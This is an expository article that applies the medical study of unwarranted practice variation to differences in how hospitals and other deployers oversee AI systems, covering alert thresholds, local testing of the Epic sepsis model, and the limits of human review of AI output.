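# Justified and unjustified differences in AI safety practices among deploying organizations

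## AI deployers, their safety practices and the medical study of variation

Hospitals, banks, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans or score applications, and they oversee those systems in very different ways. An organization that uses an AI system in its own work is usually called a *deployer*, whether or not it built the system, while one that builds a system and supplies it to others is a *developer*. Two deployers of the same system can have quite different safeguards, and an outsider cannot easily tell which differences matter. Medicine has faced a similar problem since the 1930s, when researchers began to notice that doctors treated similar patients differently. The methods they developed for telling reasonable differences from unreasonable ones are the model for what follows.

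Suppose two hospitals buy the same program for reading CT scans of the head. It looks for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull), highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score. The first hospital tested the program on a year of its own old scans before using it. A senior radiologist there audits a sample of diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that can occur as patients or scanners change. The second hospital installed the program with the supplier's settings and does none of these checks. The hospitals are hypothetical, but the program, radiologist and safety officer come from a worked example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight.

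The second hospital may not be at fault. Its radiologists may read every scan within minutes whatever the score, so that a missed flag does little harm, while the first hospital may use the score to decide which patients wait. The second hospital may also see so few head injuries that a trial on its own scans would have been inconclusive. The senior radiologist's audit may catch no errors, in which case doing without it harms nobody. It is also possible that none of this is true and the second hospital is careless. Deciding requires knowing what each hospital uses the score for, how ill its patients are, whether the extra checks prevent harm anywhere, and whether patients at the second hospital fare worse by more than chance would explain.

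### What deployers do

A developer chooses the training data, tests the model before release and writes the instructions. The deployer makes most of the other decisions, including which task the system does, which people it is used on, who reviews the output, and what happens when the output is wrong. A developer's test results cannot replace the deployer's own checks, because a program that performs well on one hospital's scanners may do worse on another's.

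The European Union's AI Act divides the duties in roughly this way. Article 14, as Gaube and colleagues note, calls for people to oversee high-risk systems. Once the high-risk rules take effect, the developer (the Act's "provider") will have to design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer will have to appoint overseers with the necessary competence and authority, follow the instructions for use and monitor the system in operation.

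Five oversight practices recur throughout this subject. In local testing, the deployer runs the system on its own cases with known answers and counts the errors. In human review, a person checks individual outputs and can correct or reject them. Monitoring covers the system's behaviour over time, and Gaube and colleagues define it as continuing observation against a benchmark, which may be a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Incident response is what the deployer does after a failure, such as halting the system, tracing the people affected and informing the developer. An appeal process lets someone affected by a result contest it before a person who has the power to change it.

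These practices work on different timescales. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report acts in real time. Someone who spots drift across thousands of scans and has the model retrained protects future patients but does nothing for those already misdiagnosed. Gaube and colleagues add a compliance layer, in which an officer can, for example, use patients' reports to order retraining.

They also count oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer might achieve this by taking over when the system reaches its limits or by catching its errors. The hardest way is to override the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. Overseers often miss errors and sometimes add their own. Some are formally responsible but lack the understanding to notice a problem or the control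 to stop it, which creates an illusion of safety. So if the first hospital's senior radiologist has no time to audit anything, the two hospitals may differ much less in practice than on their organization charts.

### Tonsils in England, hospitals in Vermont

The study of medical variation began with tonsillectomy, an operation that hardly anyone questioned. *'A Wicked Operation'* (Dwyer-Hemmings, 2018) reports that surgeons removed the tonsils of more than 80,000 British schoolchildren in 1927. According to a popular theory, infected tonsils spread disease around the body. School medical inspections identified more candidates, national insurance helped families to pay, and doctors commonly earned a fee for each operation. In 1936 a three-year-old in Brighton died under anaesthetic after surgeons had recommended the operation for a "cold and temperature". At the inquest, neither the coroner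 nor the father asked whether the child had needed surgery. Within a single town, it was hard to distinguish local habit from medical need.

In 1938, J. Alison Glover found that some English districts removed children's tonsils far more often than others where the children lived in similar neighbourhoods and had similar illnesses. He attributed the gap to differences in medical opinion. *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the highest average rate for 1932 to 1936 was 3.8 per 1,000 and the lowest 0.3, a ratio of almost thirteen to one. *Curious incidence & evidence-based policy making* (Bevan, 2018) instead describes Glover's range as twentyfold. According to Bevan, seven children a month died in England as a result of the operation.

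A check on American schoolchildren from the same decade supports Glover's reading. In Bevan's retelling, which uses round numbers, 600 of 1,000 children had already had tonsillectomies. A doctor examined the other 400 and recommended the operation for half of them. A second doctor examined the 200 whom the first had passed as healthy and recommended it for half of those. A third did the same with the remaining 100, which left 50 children for whom no doctor had recommended the operation. If the doctors had been responding to disease, the share they selected should have fallen sharply after the first round, but it stayed at half.

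Later British work also linked variation in tonsillectomy to doctors' opinions. Dwyer-Hemmings (2021), in *Regarding ‘The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy’*, recounts that the sociologist M. J. Bloor found more variation among practitioners within one area than between areas, and traced it to how individual specialists assessed a child. But a survey from the late 1950s had found that 37.9 per cent of grammar-school pupils had lost their tonsils, against 14.3 per cent in technical schools, so social class also had something to do with the variation.

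The modern field dates from 1973, when John Wennberg, a physician, and Alan Gittelsohn, a statistician, published *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, a study of Vermont. They used a data system that covered the state's whole population. This was important because a hospital's own records describe only the people it treated, while data on everyone let them compare the care a community received with its number of residents, including those who never saw a surgeon. They found wide differences between neighbouring communities in resources, use of services and spending, and concluded that doctors were far from certain how much care, or which kinds, did any good.

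Vermont was a good place to look because its population was fairly uniform, which made it harder to argue that patients in one valley were simply sicker. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* (Goodman and Goodman, 2017) describes how the profession still ignored the findings at first, then attacked them, and embraced them only after further studies had reproduced them. In one of Wennberg's follow-up studies, in Maine, communities where few children had their tonsils out spent 85 cents per head on the operation, while communities where it was popular spent $4.55, as Dartmouth Medicine reports. Nationwide, the low rate would have cost under $200 million in 1975 dollars and the high rate nearly $1 billion.

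### What makes a variation unwarranted

Neither Glover nor Wennberg thought that all doctors should do the same thing. *Variations in health care*, from the English health think tank The King's Fund, describes the task as promoting "good" variation while minimising "bad". The standard definition of the bad kind comes from Wennberg's *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (2002), which calls variations unwarranted when they "cannot be explained by type or severity of illness or by patient preferences".

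Wennberg sorted medical care into three classes because variation has different causes and remedies in each. *Effective care* has proven benefits and no serious trade-offs, so nearly every eligible patient should get it, and a low rate means underuse. His example is beta blockers after a heart attack. Among the US regions with the top-ranked heart hospitals, the share of ideal candidates who received them ranged from under 40 per cent to 83 per cent.

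In *preference-sensitive care*, two or more options are acceptable and the choice belongs to the patient, as with surgery or watchful waiting for early prostate cancer. No single rate of treatment is correct, but a rate can be wrong if it reflects what surgeons want rather than what patients want. Wennberg found that residents of New Haven were more than twice as likely as Bostonians to have coronary bypass surgery, while Bostonians had twice as many operations on the carotid artery. The two cities' overall rates of surgery were nearly identical, so comparing only those rates would not have revealed these differences.

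The amount of *supply-sensitive care* patients receive depends on the capacity available. Patients see specialists more often where there are more of them. Across the regions he compared, the number of consultations per person in the last six months of life ranged from fewer than four to 23. People in the high-use, high-cost regions did not live longer. How far the three classes fit AI oversight depends on what counts as proof of benefit and on whose preferences are at stake.

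Adapted for deployers, the definition is that a difference in oversight practice is warranted if differences in risk, evidence, or the informed preferences of the people affected explain it, and unwarranted if none of them does. In both versions, "unwarranted" describes the variation left after researchers subtract what they can explain, so it also includes the effects of anything they fail to measure.

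A Dutch study of varicose veins illustrates the difficulty. In *Attributing practice variation by its sources*, Schippa, Gaspar and colleagues (2023) used insurance records for about 5.1 million people in 90 postal regions to estimate each person's probability of seeing a specialist and of having treatment. They first made no correction, then corrected for medical need (age and obesity), and then also for preference, using stand-ins such as sex, income and recent childbirth. At each stage they calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the regional probabilities divided by their mean), which would be zero if every region were alike.

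The coefficient was between 0.87 and 0.96 for a first visit to a specialist, but only 0.14 to 0.25 for treatment among people who had already made that visit. Most of the variation therefore arose before patients reached the clinic, and Schippa and colleagues attribute a large share of it to family doctors' referrals. Surgeons' decisions narrowed the gap, although anyone who looked only at operations would have blamed the surgeons for it. But the first-visit figure also includes any differences in need and preference that the data failed to capture, and these may be considerable. Hardly anyone in the records had a claim for obesity, so adjusting for it can have made very little difference. Classifying sex as a preference and age as a need was also a contestable judgement.

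### The steps of the method

The usual scheme for measuring quality of care comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian, who in 1966 divided the evidence into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what an organization has, such as staff, equipment and written rules. Process is what it does, and outcome is what happens to the people in its care. At the first hospital, the safety officer's post is structure, the share of scans that the senior radiologist re-reads is process, and the number of missed haemorrhages is outcome. Structure is the easiest of the three to record but the least informative about safety.

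Put in order, the method has seven steps.

1. Judge which differences would be justified. A hospital that uses the score only as a second opinion may need fewer checks than one that uses it to order the queue.
2. Learn which practices reduce harm. Until someone has shown that auditing diagnoses catches missed bleeds, a hospital that skips the audit has not obviously neglected anything.
3. Measure what each organization does, as distinct from what its policy document promises.
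4. Adjust for risk. A trauma centre will miss more haemorrhages than a rural clinic because it sees more of them.
5. Remove chance. Two missed bleeds in forty patients may be a bad month.
6. Find the outliers, the organizations whose results lie further from the rest than risk and chance explain, and look into the reasons.
7. Decide whether to standardize, that is, whether to press every organization toward the same practice.

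Health-services researchers have established tools for studying variation, though some are better than others. Goodman and Goodman observe that work on the causes and consequences of variation moves much more slowly than description. Describing and explaining variation does not eliminate it, either. Van Munster and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of children's tonsil and adenoid surgery from 12 countries and found no evidence that better guidelines had reduced the variation. English data published in 2012 still showed a sixfold range in tonsillectomy rates between local areas. The range fell to 2.9-fold when the analysts excluded the highest and lowest rates, which shows that comparisons based on extremes can mislead.

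Researchers have applied only parts of the medical method to AI deployers. They have tested whether human reviewers catch a system's mistakes, and have surveyed hospitals and other organizations about which checks they run. No published study appears to have taken deployers' records of harm, adjusted them for risk, allowed for chance and identified the outliers, so using these middle steps on deployers is an untested adaptation from medicine. Even so, the AI Act already standardizes one practice by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems.

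## When a difference between deployers is justified

Whether two organizations should follow the same practice depends on the kind of practice it is. Wennberg sorts medical care into three classes on this basis, and each has a rough counterpart in AI oversight. The analogy is weakest for preference-sensitive care, because a patient who chooses an operation bears the risk herself, while the risks a deployer takes fall mostly on other people.

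### Safeguards that every deployment should have

Rankings can mislead in effective care. Even the best region in Wennberg's comparison of beta-blocker use left some ideal candidates untreated, though it looked blameless next to the others. *Determinants of Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians* (Shashar, Codish and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes relative comparisons, between providers, from absolute comparisons, between a provider and a standard of care. Effective care needs absolute comparisons, since every provider may be falling short.

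Doctors seldom withhold recommended care because they disagree with it. Wennberg (2005), in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*, gives the example of eye examinations for people with diabetes, which guidelines recommend at least every two years. In several US regions, fewer than half of the diabetic patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, had one, compared with about three-quarters in the best regions. Wennberg attributes the shortfall largely to missing infrastructure, such as a process for identifying patients who are due. Where many doctors treat the same patient, it may also be unclear who is in charge. A hospital could have similar trouble if three departments each bought an AI program and nobody kept a list of them. The programs might then go unchecked after software updates, even if everyone agreed that somebody should check them.

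The AI counterpart of effective care is a safeguard with a clear benefit and no serious drawback. A few safeguards qualify by logic alone, such as having someone monitor alerts, because an alert can't protect anyone if nobody sees it. Testing a system on local cases probably qualifies too, though the evidence that most safeguards reduce harm is much weaker than the evidence for beta blockers.

Whether a difference is justified also depends on which deployments the safeguard is for. Wennberg's group could not use insurance claims to measure some kinds of effective care, such as beta blockers after a heart attack, because the claims did not show which patients were suitable for them. Similarly, a survey that found local testing at 60 per cent of hospitals would not show how many of the rest needed it, since some might use AI only to draft staff rotas.

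*Developing Resident-Sensitive Quality Measures for Internal Medicine* recently adapted Wennberg's classes for assessing trainee doctors. It adds low-value care, which lacks supporting evidence and should be rare everywhere. An AI example might be a rule that a clerk must click "approve" on every output, with two seconds to read each one. If half of all deployers had such a rule, the other half would not need to justify lacking it.

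### Trade-offs such as an alert threshold

A woman with early breast cancer can usually choose between mastectomy, which removes the breast, and lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour but leaves a risk that the cancer will return in that breast. According to Wennberg, the share of such patients on Medicare who had a lumpectomy in 1992–93 was 48 per cent in Elyria, Ohio, 23 per cent in nearby Cleveland, 12 per cent in Columbus, and about 1 per cent in Rapid City, South Dakota.

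Wennberg doubts that women in Elyria simply wanted something different from women in Rapid City. Trials of decision aids, which explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them, have found that doctors' recommendations match patients' informed preferences poorly. In the early 1990s two group practices, in Denver and Seattle, introduced a decision aid for men with enlarged prostates. Their rate of prostate surgery fell by 40 per cent, while the rate at a comparison site in Tacoma did not change. One comparison site is weak evidence about the right national rate, but most trials for other conditions also found that informed patients chose less invasive treatment. In a separate study of people with arthritis whom doctors judged suitable for knee surgery, only 14 per cent wanted it.

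An alert threshold involves the same kind of trade-off. Suppose a program gives each hospital patient a probability, *p*, of deteriorating within a day, and alerts a nurse when *p* passes a set level. A low threshold catches more patients in time and produces more false alarms. Let *B* be the benefit of an alert for a patient who really is deteriorating, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. An alert is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

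*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

A hospital that considers one early warning worth 19 false alarms should set the alert threshold at 1/20, or 5 per cent. If it considers the warning worth nine, the threshold should be 10 per cent. So two hospitals with the same program and equally good nurses can choose different thresholds without either making a mistake. This calculation is valid only if the program's probabilities are accurate at both hospitals, and establishing that requires a test at each hospital.

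### Practices that follow staffing or vendor defaults

In their last six months of life, patients spent about six days in hospital in the US regions with the lowest rates and 20 in the region with the highest. Wennberg links such differences to supply. Regions with more staffed beds admit more patients for medical conditions, and the number of cardiologists accounts for about half the variation in visits to them. Hip fractures are an exception, since admissions for them track the number of people who break a hip and have little to do with the number of beds.

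In a region with twice as many cardiologists, each patient comes back sooner. Doctors do not notice this influence of supply, because their appointment books are always full and textbooks have no standard for how often to see a patient with stable heart failure.

Supply can also determine how a hospital oversees AI. A safety officer with time to audit 50 scans a week will probably audit 50 whether the department reads 500 or 5,000, so the audited share could be 10 per cent or 1 per cent for reasons unrelated to risk. Similarly, a vendor's default setting becomes the hospital's policy unless someone has a reason to change it. One sign that a practice is supply-sensitive is that it changes when an employee leaves or a new version of the product arrives, even though the patients and the dangers remain the same.

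In medicine the usual fault in this class is overuse, but a short-staffed deployer is more likely to do too little. The classes can also overlap. For example, an alert threshold should depend on how people weigh early warnings against false alarms, but a hospital that never changed the default is using the threshold the vendor chose.

### Whose preferences can justify a difference

A woman who chooses a lumpectomy accepts the chance of a second operation in return for keeping her breast. When a hospital raises its alert threshold, its nurses are interrupted less often and it may spend less on staff, but patients are harmed when their deterioration goes unnoticed. Similarly, a bank that lets software reject loan applications saves time, while the applicants suffer from the software's mistakes.

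Glover's school doctors are a closer parallel than Wennberg's surgical patients. Wennberg recounts that in the English districts Glover studied, a single health officer decided which children needed a tonsillectomy. When a new officer took over in Hornsey, the rate fell to a tenth of its former level within a year and stayed low for years. The children's throats and their parents' wishes cannot have changed that fast. A manager who sets an AI system's threshold has the same power, since one person's opinion becomes the practice for everyone the system affects.

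A deployer's tolerance for risk can justify a difference only where the deployer bears the consequences, as when a firm uses AI to summarize its internal meetings. Otherwise, the informed preferences of the people at risk are what count. Some systems can accommodate each person separately. A loan applicant, for instance, could ask for a human decision. A hospital ward cannot set a different alarm threshold for every patient, because a false alarm for one takes a nurse away from another. But its staff could show a group of patients the likely numbers of missed cases and false alarms at different thresholds and ask which balance they prefer.

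Even informed preferences do not always justify a difference. Most loan applicants may prefer a quick automated decision, while nearly all the errors fall on a few people with irregular incomes. The majority's preference does not show that those few have accepted the risk. A hospital might also argue that money saved on human review pays for other treatment. This can be a good reason, since patients want other treatment too, but the hospital should be able to show where the money went.

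### Unexplained differences

Mercuri (2013), in *Theory and Measurement in the Study of Medical Practice Variation*, argues that nobody has properly justified the choice of illness and preference as the criteria in Wennberg's definition, or explained how to combine them. The thesis reprints a review in which he and Amiram Gafni found 46 articles that applied the word "unwarranted" to medical practice. Thirty-two of them set out no criteria of their own, and 18 of those did not cite anyone else's. They could identify only one study of variation that had tried to measure patients' preferences, although the definition depends on them.

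In a small experiment in the same thesis, emergency doctors read descriptions of patients and chose a treatment. Ten experienced doctors followed the clinical guideline in 4.6 cases on average when they had only medical facts, and in 3.2 when the description added a social circumstance, such as alcoholism in a man who would normally receive a blood thinner. Researchers using billing records would see the extra departures only as failures to follow the guideline, though some may have been good medicine.

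The problem remains even with unusually detailed data. Groenewoud, Westert and Boer (2023), in *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks*, discuss a Dutch study in which the municipalities with the highest euthanasia rates had about 25 times the rate of those with the lowest. After adjustment for age, church attendance, income and several other characteristics, the gap was still sevenfold. Doctors' willingness to perform euthanasia and the supply of alternatives may each explain part of it. But the law requires unbearable suffering, and no regional data on such suffering exist, so some of the remaining gap could also reflect need.

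In a later paper, Mercuri and Gafni argue that researchers who show that doctors differ must also show where the differences are unwarranted and how large the unwarranted part is. This is a fair demand, and the simplest way to meet it is to use three verdicts instead of two. A difference is warranted if someone can give a good reason for it, unwarranted if the actual reason turns out to be bad, and otherwise unexplained, which justifies only an inquiry.

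Deployers should be easier to investigate than doctors, because an alert threshold is a single setting that someone chose or left alone, while a municipality's euthanasia rate results from many private conversations. An inspector can ask who set the threshold and why. Organizations can invent reasons afterwards, so a note written on the day of the decision is better evidence than an explanation given to the inspector.

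### Capacity, evidence and agency

Sutherland and Levesque have gone furthest in replacing Wennberg's unexplained remainder with explicit criteria for judging variation. They classified 190 studies for *Unwarranted clinical variation in health care* (2020) and proposed three criteria, which they explain more plainly in Health Voices. *Evidence* concerns whether a decision fits what researchers know. Departing from a guideline can still be warranted if the clinician adapted it to the circumstances or if nobody knows which option is best. *Capacity* concerns whether clinicians have the skill to provide good care and a workplace that lets them act on their decisions. *Agency* concerns whose needs drive the decision. Variation is warranted if it fits care to the patient, but not if it serves the clinician's finances.

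A difference can pass on one ground and fail on another, which a single overall score would hide. Suppose a hospital cuts its audits of AI-assisted scans from 200 a month to 50. If no study has shown how many audits are enough, the cut does not conflict with the evidence, but if the finance director ordered it to meet a savings target, it fails on the ground of agency.

Capacity is the hardest of the three to apply to deployers. If a ward stops checking a program's output because it has too few radiologists, its staff are not to blame, but the patients are in just as much danger. The shortage is a better reason to take the program off that task than to run it unchecked.

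A study of British long covid clinics supports judging differences between deployers case by case. *What is quality in long covid care* (Greenhalgh, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2024) describes work with ten clinics that wanted to make their treatment more uniform. The clinics made progress on some topics. When progress stalled on others, the researchers sat in on consultations and team meetings to find out why, and could usually explain the variation that remained. The clinics had different histories and different kinds of patient, and many patients had other illnesses that the guidelines did not cover. This support is limited, because explaining a difference does not always justify it. Still, no large trials of long covid treatments existed when the study began, and deployers deciding how to oversee AI have similarly little evidence to go on.

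### Organizations with different skills

Organizations that are good at different things may do best by practising differently. Chandra and Staiger (2007), in *Productivity Spillovers in Health Care*, developed this argument for heart attacks, where doctors can treat a patient intensively, with surgical procedures, or mainly with drugs. In their model the value of a treatment to a patient is

*U* = *bZ* + *aP* + *e*.

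Here *bZ* measures how well the treatment suits the patient's condition, and *P* is the share of local patients who receive the same treatment. The number *a* is positive because a treatment works better where it is common, as doctors learn from colleagues and hospitals build up the right support services. The last term, *e*, covers what the doctor can see but the researcher cannot. Each patient gets the treatment with the higher *U*.

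An area that treats a larger share of its patients with surgery treats a smaller share with drugs, so it becomes better at surgery and worse at drug treatment. Surgery then becomes the right choice for more of its patients, and its surgeons improve further. Two areas that start with slightly different patients can end up with very different rates of surgery, and even identical areas can end up with different rates. The model predicts that patients suited to surgery do better in surgery-heavy areas, patients suited to drugs do worse there, and average results are about the same everywhere. Chandra and Staiger found this pattern in Medicare data on heart attacks.

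Chandra and Staiger's result complicates the usual view that high-use regions overuse care. Wennberg supports this view with a study in which heart-attack patients in the highest-spending fifth of regions had a death rate 5.2 per cent higher than those in the lowest fifth. If Chandra and Staiger are right, cutting surgery in a surgery-heavy area to the average could harm the patients who gain most from it.

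Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarizes a study of radiologists looking for pneumonia. They appeared to regard missing a case as worse than treating a healthy patient, so the less skilled among them had good reason to diagnose pneumonia more often. Requiring them all to diagnose pneumonia at the same rate could make results worse overall. Similarly, a hospital whose alert program performs poorly on its own patients may be right to choose a different threshold from its neighbour's.

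But this justifies the threshold only while the program performs poorly, and does not excuse the hospital from trying to improve the program. Specialization can also harm some patients. A hospital might become very good at answering alerts while its nurses lose the habit of spotting trouble at the bedside, and patients whom the program misses would then be worse off than before. Average results could hide this, as they did for heart attacks.

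### Uniform practice where risks differ

Uniform practice among deployers can be as unjustified as variation. If 40 hospitals all leave an alert at the vendor's threshold, some may have nurses who check every patient hourly, while others may rely on the alert through most of the night. The same threshold is unlikely to suit both. This problem is harder to see than unjustified variation because no hospital stands out, so a study of variation would not detect it.

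*The Role of Electronic Medical Records in Reducing Unwarranted Clinical Variation* quotes a maxim: keep the variation across patients and limit the variation across clinicians. For deployers, this means oversight should vary with the people and dangers involved, and much less with the manager in charge.

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing frameworks rarely address how much variation is acceptable. It studies a multinational company with more than 50 business units under one AI charter. The units interpreted the charter differently, and in 2024 the company was still building a central way to check whether they complied. The paper recommends shared minimum standards, a central source of advice, and local decisions about the rest. This roughly matches the division between effective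 and preference-sensitive care, but the paper does not test whether the approach reduces harm.

### Two hospitals and one deterioration alert

To assess a regional difference in care, Groenewoud and colleagues ask first whether the care is effective, then whether need differs, then whether preferences differ, and finally what supply contributes. The version below adapts their sequence to deployers by adding a check on the measurement and a question about skill. Nobody has yet tried it on real deployers.

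Two invented hospitals, Northfield and Southfield, use the same deterioration alert. Northfield's threshold is 5 per cent and Southfield's is 10 per cent. In each hospital, 20 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate.

| Per 1,000 patients | Northfield (5%) | Southfield (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 50 |
| Deteriorating patients caught | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms | 84 | 38 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 4 | 8 |

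1. **Do the hospitals really differ?** Southfield's nurses might keep a second list of patients who score between 5 and 10 per cent and visit them anyway. They do not, so the difference is real.
2. **Does either lack a safeguard that every such deployment should have?** This comes early because no preference can excuse a missing essential. Both hospitals tested the program on their own records, and in both the alert reaches a nurse who can act on it.
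3. **Do their patients face different risks?** If Southfield's program overstated every risk by a factor of two, its 10 per cent would mean the same as Northfield's 5. The local tests rule this out, and the two hospitals treat similar patients.
4. **Can their staff do different things with an alert?** By day the hospitals have equal numbers of nurses. At night Southfield has half as many, and a false alarm there costs about twice as much because the nurse has to leave someone who needs her. If an early warning is worth 19 false alarms at Northfield, it is worth about nine and a half at Southfield at night, which puts the best threshold close to 10 per cent.
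5. **Whose preferences set the balance?** Northfield showed these figures to a group of patients, who settled on 19 false alarms for one early warning. Southfield asked nobody.
6. **Does supply, habit or a default explain the rest?** Southfield's records show that 10 per cent was the vendor's setting and that no one has reviewed it since installation.

Southfield's threshold is therefore defensible at night for as long as the nurse shortage lasts, though the shortage itself needs a separate justification. During the day the threshold is unjustified, because the only reason for it is that it was the program's default. Lowering the daytime threshold to 5 per cent would catch four more deteriorating patients per 1,000 but would also cause 46 more false alarms, or between 11 and 12 for each additional patient caught. Southfield's patients might think that is too many. If they saw the figures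 and chose to keep the threshold at 10 per cent, the difference from Northfield would be justified.

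## Which oversight practices have been shown to reduce harm

Northfield and Southfield had both tested their alert on local records, and the comparison was based on the assumption that every such hospital should. That assumption needs evidence, because skipping a safeguard is a fault only if the safeguard works. Researchers have studied local testing, human review and monitoring after deployment closely enough to judge each one. Most of this research comes from medicine, and almost none of it counts injured patients. It usually measures intermediate outcomes, such as how well a program ranks patients by risk or how many planted errors a doctor corrects.

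### Local testing and the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients do better if treatment starts early, so a program that detects sepsis before doctors do could save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

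*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests at three sites. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

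In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, of which about 7 per cent involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays and still missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Its alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients to find one such case.

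Epic disputed the findings, partly over the alert threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the hospital's threshold of six was within the range of five to eight that Epic suggested, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The definition of sepsis is a more serious problem. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model scored 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on which of three definitions the researchers used.

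Timing matters even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the Epic model's performance on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, using three different cut-off times.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
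| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already recognized the problem. Before a doctor had done so, the model did no better than chance. A hospital that tested the model on its own patients could therefore accurately report 0.87, although the relevant figure for an early warning is 0.47.

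Patrick Lyons and colleagues had already shown in 2023 how much the performance of Epic's sepsis model varied within a single network of nine hospitals. Their study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Patel and colleagues obtained the performance figures for each hospital, which range from 0.54 to 0.72. About 12 per cent of patients had sepsis in the two worst hospitals, compared with 4 or 5 per cent in the two best. If the network had tested the model only at one of its best hospitals, it would have badly overestimated how well it worked at the worst.

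In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. All four systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients, so the study does not show how well it works without that adjustment.

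The four systems still needed very different thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. False alarms also remained common, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version. They may have reasons, but the tests published by then made that choice hard to defend without good local results.

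Local testing sometimes confirms the vendor's claims. Epic also sells a Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies of it and found an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as Epic's own figure of 0.80, but individual results ranged from 0.63, in a group of covid patients, to 0.85.

These studies are strong evidence that a hospital has to test a risk model on its own patients to know how well it works for them, but they do not show that patients fare better at hospitals that do so. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the model reduced deaths, and testing protects patients only if the hospital then changes the threshold, adjusts the model or stops using it. Testing also takes money, skilled staff and enough cases. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, point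 out that the hospitals least able to pay for it often serve the patients most exposed to errors. They suggest that similar hospitals pool their data, and that vendors supply ready-made tools for local tests.

### Human review

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the usual benchmark for how well it works to have a person check an AI system's output for mistakes. This meta-analysis statistically pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each comparing people working with an AI system to whichever of the two did better alone. The combinations did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI to begin with, according to MIT Sloan's summary.

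A little arithmetic shows why the reviewer's own ability matters so much. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of a program's errors. If the program is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, review helps as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than about one in 22 correct outputs. If the program is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the limit is about one in 250. These figures treat all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. A review step that helped with a weak program may therefore do more harm than good after an upgrade, even if the reviewers are as good as before.

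*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Half of the physicians had access to a large language model. Their median score was 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Those with access were consulting the model and had no duty to check it, but they evidently disregarded much of its good advice.

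Newer experiments have tested whether doctors correct bad advice. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission (PCMedProject, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*; Epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, yet three-quarters of the group considered the drafts safe.

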